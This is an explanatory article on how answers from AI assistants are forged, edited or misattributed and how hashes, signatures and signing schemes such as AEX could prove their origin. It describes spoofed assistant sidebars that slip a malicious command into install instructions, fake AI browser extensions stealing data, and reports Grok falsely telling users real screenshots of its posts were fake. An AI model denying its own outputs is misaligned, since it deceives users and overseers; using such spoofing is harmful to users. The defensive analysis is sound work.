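# Proving that an answer really came from a given AI assistant

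## How assistants' answers are passed on and faked

An AI assistant is a chat product that answers users under a company's name, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The company that runs it is its provider. Users often pass an answer on to people who never saw the conversation. They quote it in an argument, post a picture of it or hand it to a lawyer. Those people need to know the answer's provenance, meaning where the text came from and what anyone has done to it since, but they usually have only the word of the person who passed it on.

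Lawyers and investigators in the United States increasingly use private chatbot conversations as evidence in civil and criminal cases, according to *Private ChatGPT Conversations Used as Evidence in US Court Cases* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. In the criminal case *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries to infer intent. In the civil case *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted whole conversations as evidence that the product was defective. Courts in such cases rely on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody has tampered with the platform's logs, none of which is a check that an outsider could repeat.

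### How an answer leaves the chat window

Copying and pasting is the simplest way to pass on an answer, and it leaves the least evidence of where the answer came from. The recipient gets text that anyone could have typed. A screenshot also shows the look of the product (its fonts, its logo, perhaps a date), but a forger can reproduce all of that. An exported file may hold the whole conversation in order, which gives the reader context, but anyone with a text editor can change it without leaving a trace.

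A shared link is better evidence because the provider hosts a copy of the conversation on its own website, so the recipient doesn't have to rely on the sender's copy. But Xing and colleagues point out that such links often lead to records the server can change, so the recipient may later see something different from what the sender saw. A link can also stop working. Attackers have spread malware through real shared chats, so a genuine link doesn't guarantee that the content is harmless.

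The last route is relay through another company's app. A developer buys access to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and shows the answers inside its own product. The user sees whatever label the developer puts on them. In a thread titled *Why Sonnet 4.5 instead of 4.6?* on the support forum of Cursor, a coding tool, a user had selected Claude Sonnet 4.6 but found Sonnet 4.5 named in the summary at the end of the run. The reply was that 4.6 had done the work, and that the model sometimes identifies itself as 4.5. That may well be right, but the user had two contradictory labels on one screen and could settle the matter only by taking the company's word. The episode also shows that asking a model what it is does little to help.

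Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, post to one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz reviewed the site and obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent and edit any existing post. While this flaw existed, an agent's name above a post was no evidence of who or what had written it, so even an accurate screenshot of the post could mislead.

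### Four kinds of impersonation

**An invented answer.** The forger makes up a text that no assistant produced. On June 18, 2024, an account on X posted what looked like an error message from a Russian propaganda operation. It seemed to show that a Russian-speaking operator had instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue in support of Trump and had run out of credits. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the company's models had not generated the message and that someone had apparently written it by hand. Its code was not valid JSON (a common format for exchanging data between programs) and misnamed the model. The original post drew five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further and brought inquiries from mainstream media.

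Both flaws that OpenAI listed came from the forger's carelessness. A forger who copied a real error message and changed only the instruction inside it would have avoided both, and outsiders would have had no evidence of the forgery except OpenAI's denial.

Google faced a larger wave of fakes in May 2024, just after it had put AI Overviews, which are machine-written summaries, at the top of its US search results. In a post titled *AI Overviews*, Google wrote that people had shared a "very large number of faked screenshots", including some that showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It said those overviews never appeared. The company conceded that other absurd results were real, including an answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" that drew on a satirical article, so readers could hardly have identified the fakes by how absurd they were.

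Google advised people to check screenshots by running the search again. This is a weak test because, according to the same post, Google had already made more than a dozen changes to stop bad overviews from appearing. A genuine screenshot of a bad answer would fail the test once the problem was fixed. The test is even weaker for a chat assistant, because the same question can produce a different answer each time.

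Anthropic, too, has denied a viral post on X claiming that the company had banned a user, according to the technology news site BleepingComputer in *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real*.

A provider's denial carries weight because the provider has records that nobody else has. But the provider is also an interested party, and the assistant's statements about its own posts are unreliable. In July 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, published a post on X in the first person as if it were Musk, then a follow-up apology. Almost a day later the original was gone. *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (Spitfire News) reports that Grok then told users the screenshots of it were fake. Two days after that, an X user attached a note, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2025), to a different Grok screenshot. The user called the image fake and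 acknowledged that Grok had made "wild statements" the day before, but gave as grounds only that no credible source existed for this one. Fakes therefore also do harm by making true records easier to dismiss.

**An edited answer** comes from a real conversation that someone changed afterwards. In a 2023 article, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab demonstrated this with two screenshots. The first showed a ChatGPT exchange about why signed provenance information matters. In the second, ChatGPT's answer to the same question was "I don't know ... It doesn't, maybe?" That answer had been edited in the browser before the screenshot was taken. Every browser lets its user do this, and the result is hard to detect. The browser draws the false words with the same fonts and spacing as the true ones, and the image shows no signs of retouching because only the page was edited.

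Real deceptions of this kind seldom come to light, which may say more about how hard they are to spot than about how rare they are. OpenAI did catch a small alteration in the Russian troll case. The same X account had earlier posted comments that OpenAI's models really had written, and one of them contained a term of abuse that the model had not produced. Something or someone had added it before posting. (The account passed these comments off as a person's, so the alteration did not put words in ChatGPT's mouth, though the same step would have served.)

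A user can also mislead people without changing a word of the answer. Assistants let users rewrite an earlier question, ask for a new answer or delete messages, so one conversation can have several branches. A user can tell the assistant to argue that the earth is flat, then share its exact reply without the instruction.

**Some services do not run the model they name.** The customer is deceived first and may pass on the answer in good faith. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unofficial resellers of well-known models in *Real Money, Fake Models*, and 11 of the 24 access points failed a check of whether the output matched the advertised model. There may also be no model at all. Nagli wrote that Moltbook "had no mechanism to verify" whether an agent was an AI or "just a human with a script", as an earlier Fortune (2026) article reported.

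**A fake interface** appears to the user to belong to the assistant but belongs to someone else. *AiFrame*, a report by Kahllon that the security company LayerX published in February 2026, described 30 Chrome browser extensions that posed as AI tools, many under the names of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Together they had more than 260,000 users, and Google's Chrome Web Store had featured several of them.

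The extension that LayerX analysed in detail covered the page the user was visiting with a full-screen frame, loaded from a server at claude.tapnetic.pro, an address unrelated to Anthropic. Whoever ran that server could change the interface at any time without submitting a new version to the store. The extension could also extract the text of the page underneath and send it to the same server, and 15 of the extensions read email in Gmail. LayerX documented data theft but did not report that the operators had altered any answers, although they controlled everything that appeared in the frame.

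SquareX's *AI Sidebar Spoofing* demonstrates how a browser extension could show users doctored answers, though it does not claim that criminals had done this. SquareX, a browser security company, built an extension that imitates the assistant panel at the side of Perplexity's Comet browser. When a user asked how to install Homebrew, a popular tool for Mac computers, the false panel gave the correct instructions with one line changed to give the attacker control of the machine. SquareX found that the attack also worked in Brave, Edge and Firefox. In October, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's Atlas browser, then a day old, was vulnerable too. A victim could take an unaltered screenshot of the false panel, and it would show words that Perplexity's assistant never wrote.

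### Hashes, signatures, certificates and timestamps

Tools older than chatbots could settle many of these cases. A toy example shows how they fit together, using numbers small enough to check by hand but far too small to be secure. A patient asks an assistant from an imaginary company, Example AI, about a medicine, and it answers, "Take 2 tablets a day". She forwards the answer to her brother, who wants to know whether the assistant produced those words.

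A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from data. For the toy version, count A as 1, B as 2 and so on up to Z as 26, let digits stand for themselves, add everything up, and keep the remainder after division by 33. The answer adds up to 149, which leaves 17. If someone changes the 2 to a 5, the total is 152 and the hash becomes 20. A real hash function such as SHA-256 does the same job much better. Its output is 256 bits long, it changes unpredictably when a single character changes, and nobody has published two texts that share a value. (The toy version fails badly on that last point: any rearrangement of the same letters gives 17 again.)

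If the brother already knows the correct hash, he can use it to detect a change in the text. He cannot use it to determine who produced the text, because a forger can compute a hash too.

For that Example AI needs a pair of keys. It multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. It then publishes the numbers 33 and 3 as its public key and keeps the number 7 secret as its private key. The 7 is no accident: 3 × 7 is 21, which leaves 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and this relation is what makes the two keys undo each other. To sign the answer, the company raises the hash to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

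17⁷ = 410,338,673, which leaves 8.

The 8 is the digital signature, a value that only the holder of the private key can produce for given data and that anyone can check with the public key. The brother computes the hash of the text he received and gets 17. He then cubes the signature to get 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33, matching the hash. If his sister, or anyone else along the way, had changed the 2 to a 5, he would have got 20 from the text and 17 from the signature. With numbers this small, a forger could try all 33 possible signatures, or factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real keys of this type use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in practice.

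A forger can still make his own key pair, sign "Take 5 tablets a day" with it, and post the public key under the heading "Example AI's key". The brother's check would then succeed. A certificate guards against this. It is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a named party. A certificate authority, a company that checks such claims, signs the statement that the key (33, 3) belongs to Example AI. The brother's software can verify that signature because the makers of browsers and operating systems install the authorities' public keys in advance. The usual format is called X.509, and as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab explained, the same type of certificate is used to secure websites and sign email. The brother still has to trust that the authority checked properly, but this takes less trust than believing every stranger who forwards a text.

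Example AI could include a date in what it signs, but readers would have to trust the company to date it correctly, and a thief who stole the private key could sign a forgery today and date it last year. A trusted timestamp comes from an independent service, which receives the hash, 17, adds the current time and signs the two together without seeing the text. The timestamp proves that the text existed by then, but not who wrote it, and a forger can get one for a forgery too.

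Hashes can also link the parts of a conversation. In Xing and colleagues' design, each question and its answer form one unit, and each unit's hash is calculated partly from the hash of the unit before. Suppose the patient then asks whether she may double the dose, and the assistant answers "Never". To keep the sums short, this example counts only the answers. The letters of "Never" add up to 64. Adding the earlier hash of 17 gives 81, which leaves 15. If someone later changes the first answer to 5 tablets, its hash becomes 20 and the second hash becomes 18, although the second answer is unchanged. A signature on the last hash therefore covers all the earlier units too.

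### Why a secure connection leaves the user with no proof

Users of ChatGPT or Claude rely on certificates and signatures every time they open the site. Their browsers connect through TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". But a user can't prove to a doubter that an answer came from the assistant by saving the encrypted session, because the server signs only data used to set up the connection, not the answers sent over it.

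When the browser connects, the server presents a certificate for its web address and signs the opening messages, which include fresh random values from both sides. This lets the browser verify that it has reached the holder of that address. The two sides also use the opening messages to work out shared secret keys that no eavesdropper can learn. They encrypt everything they send afterwards with these keys, including the assistant's answer, and attach a short tag to each piece so that the receiver can detect tampering, but the server never signs the answer.

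In the toy example, let the shared secret be 11 and let the tag be the message's hash plus the secret. The answer "Take 2 tablets a day" hashes to 17, so it arrives with the tag 17 + 11 = 28. The patient's browser knows the secret, computes the same tag, and accepts the message. She can trust that the message came from the server because only she and the server know the secret, and she did not write the message herself. Her brother can't rule out that she wrote it, since she could have written "Take 5 tablets a day" and attached the equally valid tag 20 + 11 = 31. Real TLS tags are far stronger than this sum, and the protocol uses different keys for each direction, but both ends hold both sets of keys, so the recording proves nothing to anyone who suspects the user.

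TLS does not protect against a fake interface either. It secures the connection between the browser and a server, but an extension draws its frame inside the browser after the genuine page has arrived. The address bar can therefore correctly show one site while the text on the screen comes from another. A certificate for claude.tapnetic.pro would confirm only that the server belongs to whoever controls that address.

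TLS works as designed here. It is meant to protect two parties from outsiders. A shared secret is enough for that, and it takes much less computation than signing every message. To convince a third party, the user needs something she could not have made herself, such as the provider's signature on the answer.

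## What it can mean that an answer came from an assistant

Suppose the patient's brother now has a valid signature from Example AI on "Take 2 tablets a day", and he tells a doubtful friend that the assistant said this. His statement combines at least seven claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could be false here |
|---|---|---|
| The company's service sent this text | The company's signature, or a record on its servers | The sister typed the words herself |
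| A particular model and version produced it | Evidence of what ran on the company's computers | A cheaper model answered under the same name |
| It answered this request | A proof that covers the question as well as the answer | She had asked about a different medicine |
| The service sent it at this time | A trusted timestamp | The answer is two years old |
| Nothing before or after it is missing | A record of the whole exchange | The next line read "unless you have kidney disease" |
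| The company stands behind it | A statement from someone who can speak for the company | The company tells users not to rely on it for medical advice |
| It is true | The leaflet, or a pharmacist | The right dose is one tablet |

Almost any combination of these claims can be true while the rest are false. For example, the sister could have invented the answer and still got the dose right, in which case only the last claim would be true. A signature directly supports the first claim, and it can help with the third and fourth if the company signs the question and the date along with the answer. The company can also include the model's name in the signed data, but the reader still has to trust the company about which model it used.

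*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to sign answers that programs fetch through an API. Guan acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't prove that the answer is true, that no hidden instructions influenced it, that a specific set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) produced it, or that the provider behaved honestly in other respects.

### Words that the user supplied

Suppose a user types, "Repeat after me: take 5 tablets a day." If the assistant complies, its service did send those words, so a signature covering only the reply is valid. Someone who sees only the reply will think that the assistant recommended the dose. A user can also paste in a paragraph of her own, ask for it back word for word, and get a valid signature on text that a human wrote.

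Signing the request together with the answer lets people see what the assistant was asked to say, but only if they look at the request. Around New Year 2026, Reuters, Newsweek, CNBC and other outlets ran headlines claiming that Grok had apologised for generating sexualised images of minors. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note", and that most of the coverage left this out. Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one that ended "Deal with it." Both texts came from Grok, but xAI had posted neither and, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026), had said nothing for days. The request was public, so catching the mistake didn't require cryptography.

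Developers who use a model through an API can also write the assistant's side of the conversation themselves. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". This has honest uses, such as showing the model the style of answer the developer wants. But a developer could also insert a message in which the assistant recommends 5 tablets, then ask whether to take them with food. If the model answers "Yes, with food", only that last reply is authentic. By itself, a signature on the whole request would show only that the developer sent those messages. The software that checks the signature must also show the reader which messages the provider generated and which it only received.

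With Claude 4.5 and earlier models, a developer can even write the start of the answer. In Anthropic's example, a multiple-choice question asks for the Latin for "ant". The developer supplies "The answer is (" and the model adds "C". Someone who sees only the joined text may think Claude wrote the whole sentence, when it wrote only the letter. Newer Claude models reject requests that include the start of the answer.

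### Instructions that the reader cannot see

ChatGPT users can save custom instructions, which the service applies to all their chats. These can run to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, on most paid plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* tells users that people who open a shared link will not see the instructions. A user could save "Whenever I mention Brand X, warn that it is unsafe", open a new chat, ask an innocent question about Brand X and share the result. The link would show the question and ChatGPT's real answer, but not the instruction that caused it. Memory, which carries facts over from earlier chats, can have the same effect even when nobody means to deceive. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that carry their maker's instructions, can also have this effect, though OpenAI is now retiring them.

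Providers write hidden instructions too. In July 2025 Grok posted extremist and antisemitic content for about 16 hours, and xAI blamed faulty instructions, as Wccftech reported. The posts really came from Grok, but they are poor evidence of how it answered a week earlier or later, and someone who sees one without a date can't know that.

A provider could sign the hidden text along with the visible request, but often it could not show that text to the reader, because custom instructions and memory may hold private facts about the user. It could instead sign only a flag for whether any custom instructions or memories were active. Readers could then see when the visible question may not explain the answer, without seeing the private text.

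Showing that nothing is missing is also hard, because it is unclear how much of the record is enough. A ChatGPT link can contain a single response, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, so the reader may not even have the question. Even a full conversation may be too little. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a 16-year-old's death by suicide, used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". Its court filing appealed to a "full reading of his chat history", as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Proving that every quoted message was authentic would not have settled this argument, which was about the surrounding messages. A signature on a whole conversation can show that no message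 in it is missing, but not how many other conversations the user had.

### The same model in another company's product

A company that builds a product on another provider's model usually adds its own instructions, and it may filter or rewrite the model's output. If a health app that runs on Claude recommends a dose, "Claude said this" may be true if "Claude" means the model, but not if it means Anthropic's own chat product, which never sent the text. To prove the whole path from model to user, a reader would need Anthropic's signature on the model's output and the app company's signature on the text the user received.

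The company in between can also misstate which model it uses, and the reseller audit by Zhang and colleagues shows how hard this is to check from outside. They began with papers from two 2024 research conferences and found 92 projects whose public code used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one unofficial service. They then searched other public code for the web addresses of these services and arrived at 17 services named in 187 papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three popular services on eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 endpoints, each being one service's access point for one advertised model.

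The main test was a model fingerprint, which compares an endpoint's answers to set questions with those of known models and picks the closest. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, some much more seriously than others. In seven cases, the closest match was another model from the same developer, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash where the service advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the other four, the closest match came from a different developer. For instance, one endpoint advertised as GPT-4o-mini most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

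False alarms probably don't explain the total. When the researchers ran the same check on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly failed honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average. Particular matches are less certain. The fingerprint matched two services' GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, another small model, yet both scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. The researchers acknowledge that such a swap should have produced a much larger gap. The fingerprint can only identify models in its reference collection, so the services may have been running a stronger model that wasn't in it.

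The largest difference in performance occurred where the fingerprint matched. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three unofficial services, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. One question concerned a patient in labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her. Google's API returned the right answer in all three runs, while all three services returned the same wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the right model but cut its reasoning short to save money. If so, the answers did come from Gemini 2.5 Flash but weren't what Google's customers would have received, so a useful claim about the model has to cover its settings as well as its name.

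The audit covers one period, and the team does not extend its endpoint results to the 14 services it didn't test. The team calls a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint "deceptive", but does not claim to know what the operators intended. Four of the 17 services had shut down by the time the team wrote up its work, so nobody can now check the answers researchers got from them.

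### Whose statement it is

An assistant that searches the web may return a sentence that someone else wrote. The assistant's service sent the sentence, but the assertion comes from the web page. OpenAI's terms for education customers call material from outside services "Third-Party Output" and disclaim responsibility for it. A signature on the answer would cover the borrowed sentence like the rest, unless the provider also marked where the quotation began and ended and which page it came from.

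German courts have been less willing to let companies deny responsibility for their AI systems' output. A court in Munich treated a Google AI Overview as a new statement by Google, DW reported, and rejected the defence that users could check the linked sources. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction barring xAI from spreading a false statement Grok had posted about the association Campact, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. The law firm CMS describes a third case, in which a company lost after arguing that it was not responsible for its chatbot's false statements about medical specialist titles.

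These rulings show that "the company stands behind it" can mean either that the company endorses an answer or that it is legally responsible for it. A company endorses an answer when someone with the authority to do so adopts it as the company's view. A court can hold the company responsible even for an answer that nobody there has endorsed or read. A signature that software adds to every answer could help a claimant prove that the service sent the words, but it is not an endorsement.

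Asking again would have been as weak a test in the Munich and Hamburg cases as it was for the faked AI Overviews. According to DAC Beachcroft, Google argued that the disputed overview no longer appeared for the same search terms. Grok answered the Campact question correctly in a test by heise online.

### One answer picked from two hundred

Since the same question can bring different answers, a user can keep asking until she gets the one she wants. Suppose an assistant gives a certain embarrassing answer 1% of the time. A single try misses it with probability 0.99. If the tries are independent, 200 of them all miss it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, which is about 0.13. The user therefore gets the embarrassing answer at least once with probability

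1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Just 69 tries give a user a slightly better than 50% chance of getting a rare answer at least once. She can then share only that answer, with a valid signature, the true question and the correct time. She has hidden no instructions and changed nothing, but readers will get a false idea of how the assistant usually answers.

How much a reader can learn from an answer depends on how the user selected it. Suppose she is unsure whether the assistant gives this answer 90% of the time or 1% of the time. If she knows that the user asked only once, the answer is 90 times as likely under the first theory as under the second, so it is strong evidence for the first. If the user asked 200 times and showed her the worst result, such an answer was almost certain to turn up under the first theory and 87% likely under the second. The ratio falls from 90 to about 1.15. The proof still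 establishes that the answer came from the assistant, but she learns almost nothing about which theory is right.

The New York Times and OpenAI disputed how the newspaper had obtained ChatGPT answers that closely reproduced its articles, after the newspaper sued over them. OpenAI (2024) suggested that the newspaper had either told the model to reproduce the text or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". In a court filing quoted by Carrier Management (2024), the company put the number at "tens of thousands of attempts". The Times replied that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). A reliable count of the attempts would have been useful evidence, but signatures on the passages would not, because OpenAI did not object that the newspaper had made them up.

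A provider could sign such a count, but a user could avoid an accurate count by spreading her attempts over several accounts. Readers can also run the question again. If an answer has at least a 1% chance of appearing in each run, it will be absent from all of 299 fresh runs less than 5% of the time, so its absence from all 299 is decent evidence that its chance is below 1%. This works only while the same model is available with the same settings and hidden instructions.

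### Proving that an assistant did not write something

Teachers and editors often want to know whether an AI wrote a text, and they may not care which one. Statistical signs in the wording can sometimes give them a rough answer. A person who quotes Claude by name has to show that Claude in particular wrote the words, which a signature or a provider's record could prove. A provider embarrassed by a fake has the hardest task, because it wants to show that its assistant did not write the words.

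One authentic record is enough to prove that a service sent a text, but proving that it never did requires checking every answer the service has sent and showing that none is missing from the records. The lack of a signature proves little, since people can copy the words of a signed answer without the signature. A provider also can't argue that its assistant would never produce a particular sentence, because a user may be able to get almost any sentence by asking for it word for word.

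The provider can search its logs for the answer, but outsiders can't repeat the search, and the logs may have gaps by design. For example, Anthropic lists its Messages API, except for some models, as eligible for zero data retention, which means the company doesn't keep a customer's requests and answers. An exact search would also miss an authentic answer that someone had translated or slightly misquoted. A provider could publish a hash of its logs every day, which would stop it from quietly deleting an entry later. But it could still leave an answer out before publishing that day's hash, so anyone who accepts the search result is trusting the provider to have logged everything.

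Narrower denials are easier to prove. If a signed record shows that the fourth reply in a conversation was "Take 2 tablets a day", then a screenshot of that reply saying "Take 5 tablets a day" is false, provided the record includes any replies the user regenerated. This works for edited answers, but an invented answer has no original to compare it with, and a careful forger will not say which conversation it came from. The provider can then only reply that the forger has offered no proof, and people will take that seriously only if an honest user could easily have supplied some.

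## Signing an answer when it is produced

An honest user could easily prove where an answer came from if the provider signed every answer before sending it. The toy signature on "Take 2 tablets a day" left out most of the difficulties. A real service has to decide which data to sign, tie the answer to its request, handle answers that arrive a few words at a time, and ensure that a third party can still find the right key later. AEX, Guan's proposal of March 2026, has rules for each of these, though its rules for keys are the least detailed.

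AEX leaves an existing API as it is. The client (the program that sends the request) adds one field, "attestation", to the request. The service returns its usual answer plus a field of the same name. The returned field holds a hash of the request, a hash of the answer, the name of the issuer (whoever signs), an identifier for the key, and the signature.

### Choosing the exact data

The simplest method is to join the question and the answer into one string and sign that. EigenAI, an API service from Eigen Labs, works this way. According to Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature*, the signed message consists of a network number, the model's name, the request text and the answer text, with no separators to mark where the request ends and the answer begins.

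Suppose a user types "What is the right dose? Take 5 tablets a day." and the model replies "Please check the leaflet." The user can later present "What is the right dose?" as the question and everything after it as the answer. The signature still verifies because the joined string hasn't changed. A skeptic who follows the published steps will conclude that the model recommended 5 tablets. With this format, a successful check proves only that the combined text is authentic, although Eigen Labs tells readers it proves that the prompt and the output are. The format also drops the labels that show who wrote each earlier message, and it doesn't record the time.

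AEX signs structured data instead. Requests and answers in most of these APIs are JSON objects, in which names and quotation marks show where each piece of text starts and stops. The trouble with JSON is that there are many ways to write the same object:

`{"model": "example-1", "temperature": 1.0}`

`{"temperature":1,"model":"example-1"}`

A program treats these two lines as equal, but SHA-256 gives them unrelated hashes. If a server along the way reordered the fields, a genuine answer would fail the check. AEX therefore first rewrites every object in a canonical form, using a published standard that fixes the order of the fields, removes unnecessary spaces and allows only one way to write each number. Both lines become `{"model":"example-1","temperature":1}`.

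The issuer puts a short label in front of the canonical text and hashes the two together. Requests get the label AEX-REQ-V1 and complete answers get AEX-RESP-V1, so nobody can pass off the hash of a request as the hash of an answer. The issuer then signs the attestation with Ed25519, a common signature scheme that serves the same purpose as the toy keys 33, 3 and 7 but uses different mathematics.

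AEX has no separate field for the model's name, but its hash covers the whole response, which in OpenAI's format already includes a model name. Times of issue and expiry are optional. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes that the provider sign the model's name and version, a hash of its weights, the time and a sequence number, along with the hashes of the request and the answer.

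### Tying the answer to its request

The client knows what it sent, so it can compute the request's hash itself and compare it with the signed one. If the two differ, someone changed the request on the way. But some changes are harmless. A company's own gateway, the server through which all its requests pass, may add a tracking number to each. AEX lets the client choose one of three binding modes:

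- `full` covers the entire request apart from the attestation field.
- `top_level_exclude` covers everything except the fields that the client names.
- `top_level_include` covers only the fields that the client names.

The last mode also records which of the named fields were missing. For example, a client might list "messages", "model" and "tools" (outside functions that the model may use) but send a request without tools. If a server in the middle adds tools, the provider hashes a request that includes them, while the client's hash records that the field was missing. The two hashes differ, so the check fails.

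This flexibility suits a client that wants to protect itself. It is riskier for an outsider, because the person offering the proof also chose the mode. A user could bind only "model" and leave out "messages", which contains her question. The signature would be valid but would not prove what she asked. Checking software would have to show the outsider which fields the hash covers.

Some intermediaries change requests or answers for good reasons, such as removing personal details. AEX lets them sign a receipt for each change, linking the hash of the text before the change to the hash after it. If a health app rewrote answers from another provider's model, the receipt would connect the provider's signed output to the text the user received. However, the reader can't see the original, and the receipt doesn't show that the rewriting was sensible.

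The client can also send a nonce, a random value used only once, which the issuer includes in the attestation. If the client checks this value, an attacker can't answer a new request with an old signed response. Guan also recommends nonces for privacy, since without one anyone can hash a short list of likely questions and look for a match. A nonce prevents attackers from hashing such a list in advance and hides whether two people asked the same thing. It doesn't stop someone who holds the whole attestation, because the nonce is readable there in Guan's examples.

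Finally, the client can mark attestation as "required". A service that can't sign should then return an error instead of an ordinary unsigned answer. Without this flag, a service could stop signing without many clients noticing. But an attacker in the middle could delete the flag before it reached the service, so the client software also has to refuse unsigned answers.

### Signing a stream

Assistants usually send an answer in chunks while the model is still writing. Signing each chunk separately would not be enough, because someone could remove one and leave the other signatures valid. AEX links the chunks in a hash chain and signs the final value. In the formulas below, ‖ means "followed by", *r* is the hash of the request the client sent, and *e* is the hash of the request the service actually ran (the same as *r* if nobody rewrote it):

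chain₀ = SHA-256(AEX-STREAM-V1 ‖ r ‖ e)

Hᵢ = SHA-256(AEX-CHUNK-V1 ‖ i ‖ canonical form of chunk i)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Suppose the patient asks, "May I double the dose?", and the answer arrives in three chunks, "Do", "not" and "double it". The toy hash can stand in for SHA-256 if we add a rule for joining two hashes, which is to double the first, add the second, and keep the remainder after division by 33. Doubling makes the order matter. The letters of the question add up to 183, which leaves a remainder of 18, so *r* and *e* are both 18. Joining them gives 2 × 18 + 18 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 21, so chain₀ is 21. The total for each chunk is its letter total plus its position.

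| Chunk | Position + letters | Hᵢ | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do | 1 + 19 = 20 | 20 | 2 × 21 + 20 = 62, leaves 29 |
| not | 2 + 49 = 51 | 18 | 2 × 29 + 18 = 76, leaves 10 |
| double it | 3 + 88 = 91 | 25 | 2 × 10 + 25 = 45, leaves 12 |

Example AI signs the 12. An attacker then drops the second chunk, so the patient reads "Do double it". Her software counts "double it" as chunk 2 and gets 2 + 88 = 90, which leaves 24. It then calculates the next chain value from 29 as 2 × 29 + 24 = 82, which leaves 16. This doesn't match the signed value of 12, so the software rejects the answer. The signed data also include the number of chunks, which is three, and she has only two.

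The last chunk carries the signature, so if it is dropped, the stream ends unsigned and the software reports a truncated answer. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way. With a checkpoint on the value 10, the patient would know that "Do not" was authentic and that something should have followed.

To use this proof later, the user must save the chunks exactly as they arrived, with their surrounding data. Pasted text would not be enough, because the final value depends on how the text was split. "Do not double it" would give one value if it arrived as "Do not" and "double it", and a different value if it arrived in three chunks.

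### What the AEX tests covered

Guan built a prototype that passed all 29 unit tests, 25 tests of the parts working together and 6 tests in a browser. Some tests checked that the software detected altered requests, altered answers and truncated streams. Guan then timed five successful scenarios 20 times each. The median time was 0.495 milliseconds for checking an ordinary answer, 0.843 for a stream and 1.491 for the slowest case, a stream with a receipt for rewritten output.

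These figures support the view that the cryptography takes little compute. They provide little evidence about running the scheme at a large provider, because everything ran on one computer, with a simulator that always gave the same replies in place of the language model. Guan reports no compatible version written by anyone else, and a second implementation would help reveal small disagreements about canonical form.

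Guan also notes that AEX can't rule out hidden searches by the service or prove which hardware the model ran on. The most basic limit is that a malicious issuer can sign anything, and the signature shows only that this issuer signed it.

### Finding the key, and losing it

To check a signature, a reader needs the issuer's public key. In AEX, each issuer publishes its keys in a file at a fixed path on its own website, and the site's ordinary certificate shows that the file came from that address. But a forger can register examp1e-ai.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and publish a valid key file there. Guan therefore requires checking software to have its own rule for which issuers it trusts, such as a fixed list. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of services that relay requests to models, similarly says that the protection signed responses offer depends on what the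 issuer signed and whom the client trusts.

An AI provider could also publish its key in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Mail services already do this with the keys used to check email signatures. An extension of DNS signs the entries, which lets a reader detect false ones. The provider could also send a certificate with each signature, so the reader wouldn't have to look up the key. Eigen Labs lists its signer's address in its documentation, and anyone can look up the signer in a registry on the Ethereum blockchain.

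Providers also have to replace keys, because a thief can do more with a key the longer it is in use. Sharif proposes three layers of keys. A root key lasts for years and stays in tamper-resistant hardware. The provider uses it to certify keys that last months, and uses those to certify the keys that sign answers, which last days or weeks. A thief who copied one of the short-lived keys could imitate only one deployment of one model, but with the root key could forge everything below it.

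Under Sharif's rules, a retired key stays on the public list for a recommended 30 days and then goes into the provider's archive. The draft doesn't explain how an outsider would retrieve it. Sharif also recommends that checking software accept only answers whose timestamp is within 300 seconds of the current time. Both rules make sense for a program that checks each answer as it arrives, but the software would reject the answer if the patient's brother opened her message ten minutes late. A court examining a two-year-old conversation would have neither a fresh timestamp nor a listed key. A scheme meant for outsiders would need a permanent public record of old keys and the dates they were valid.

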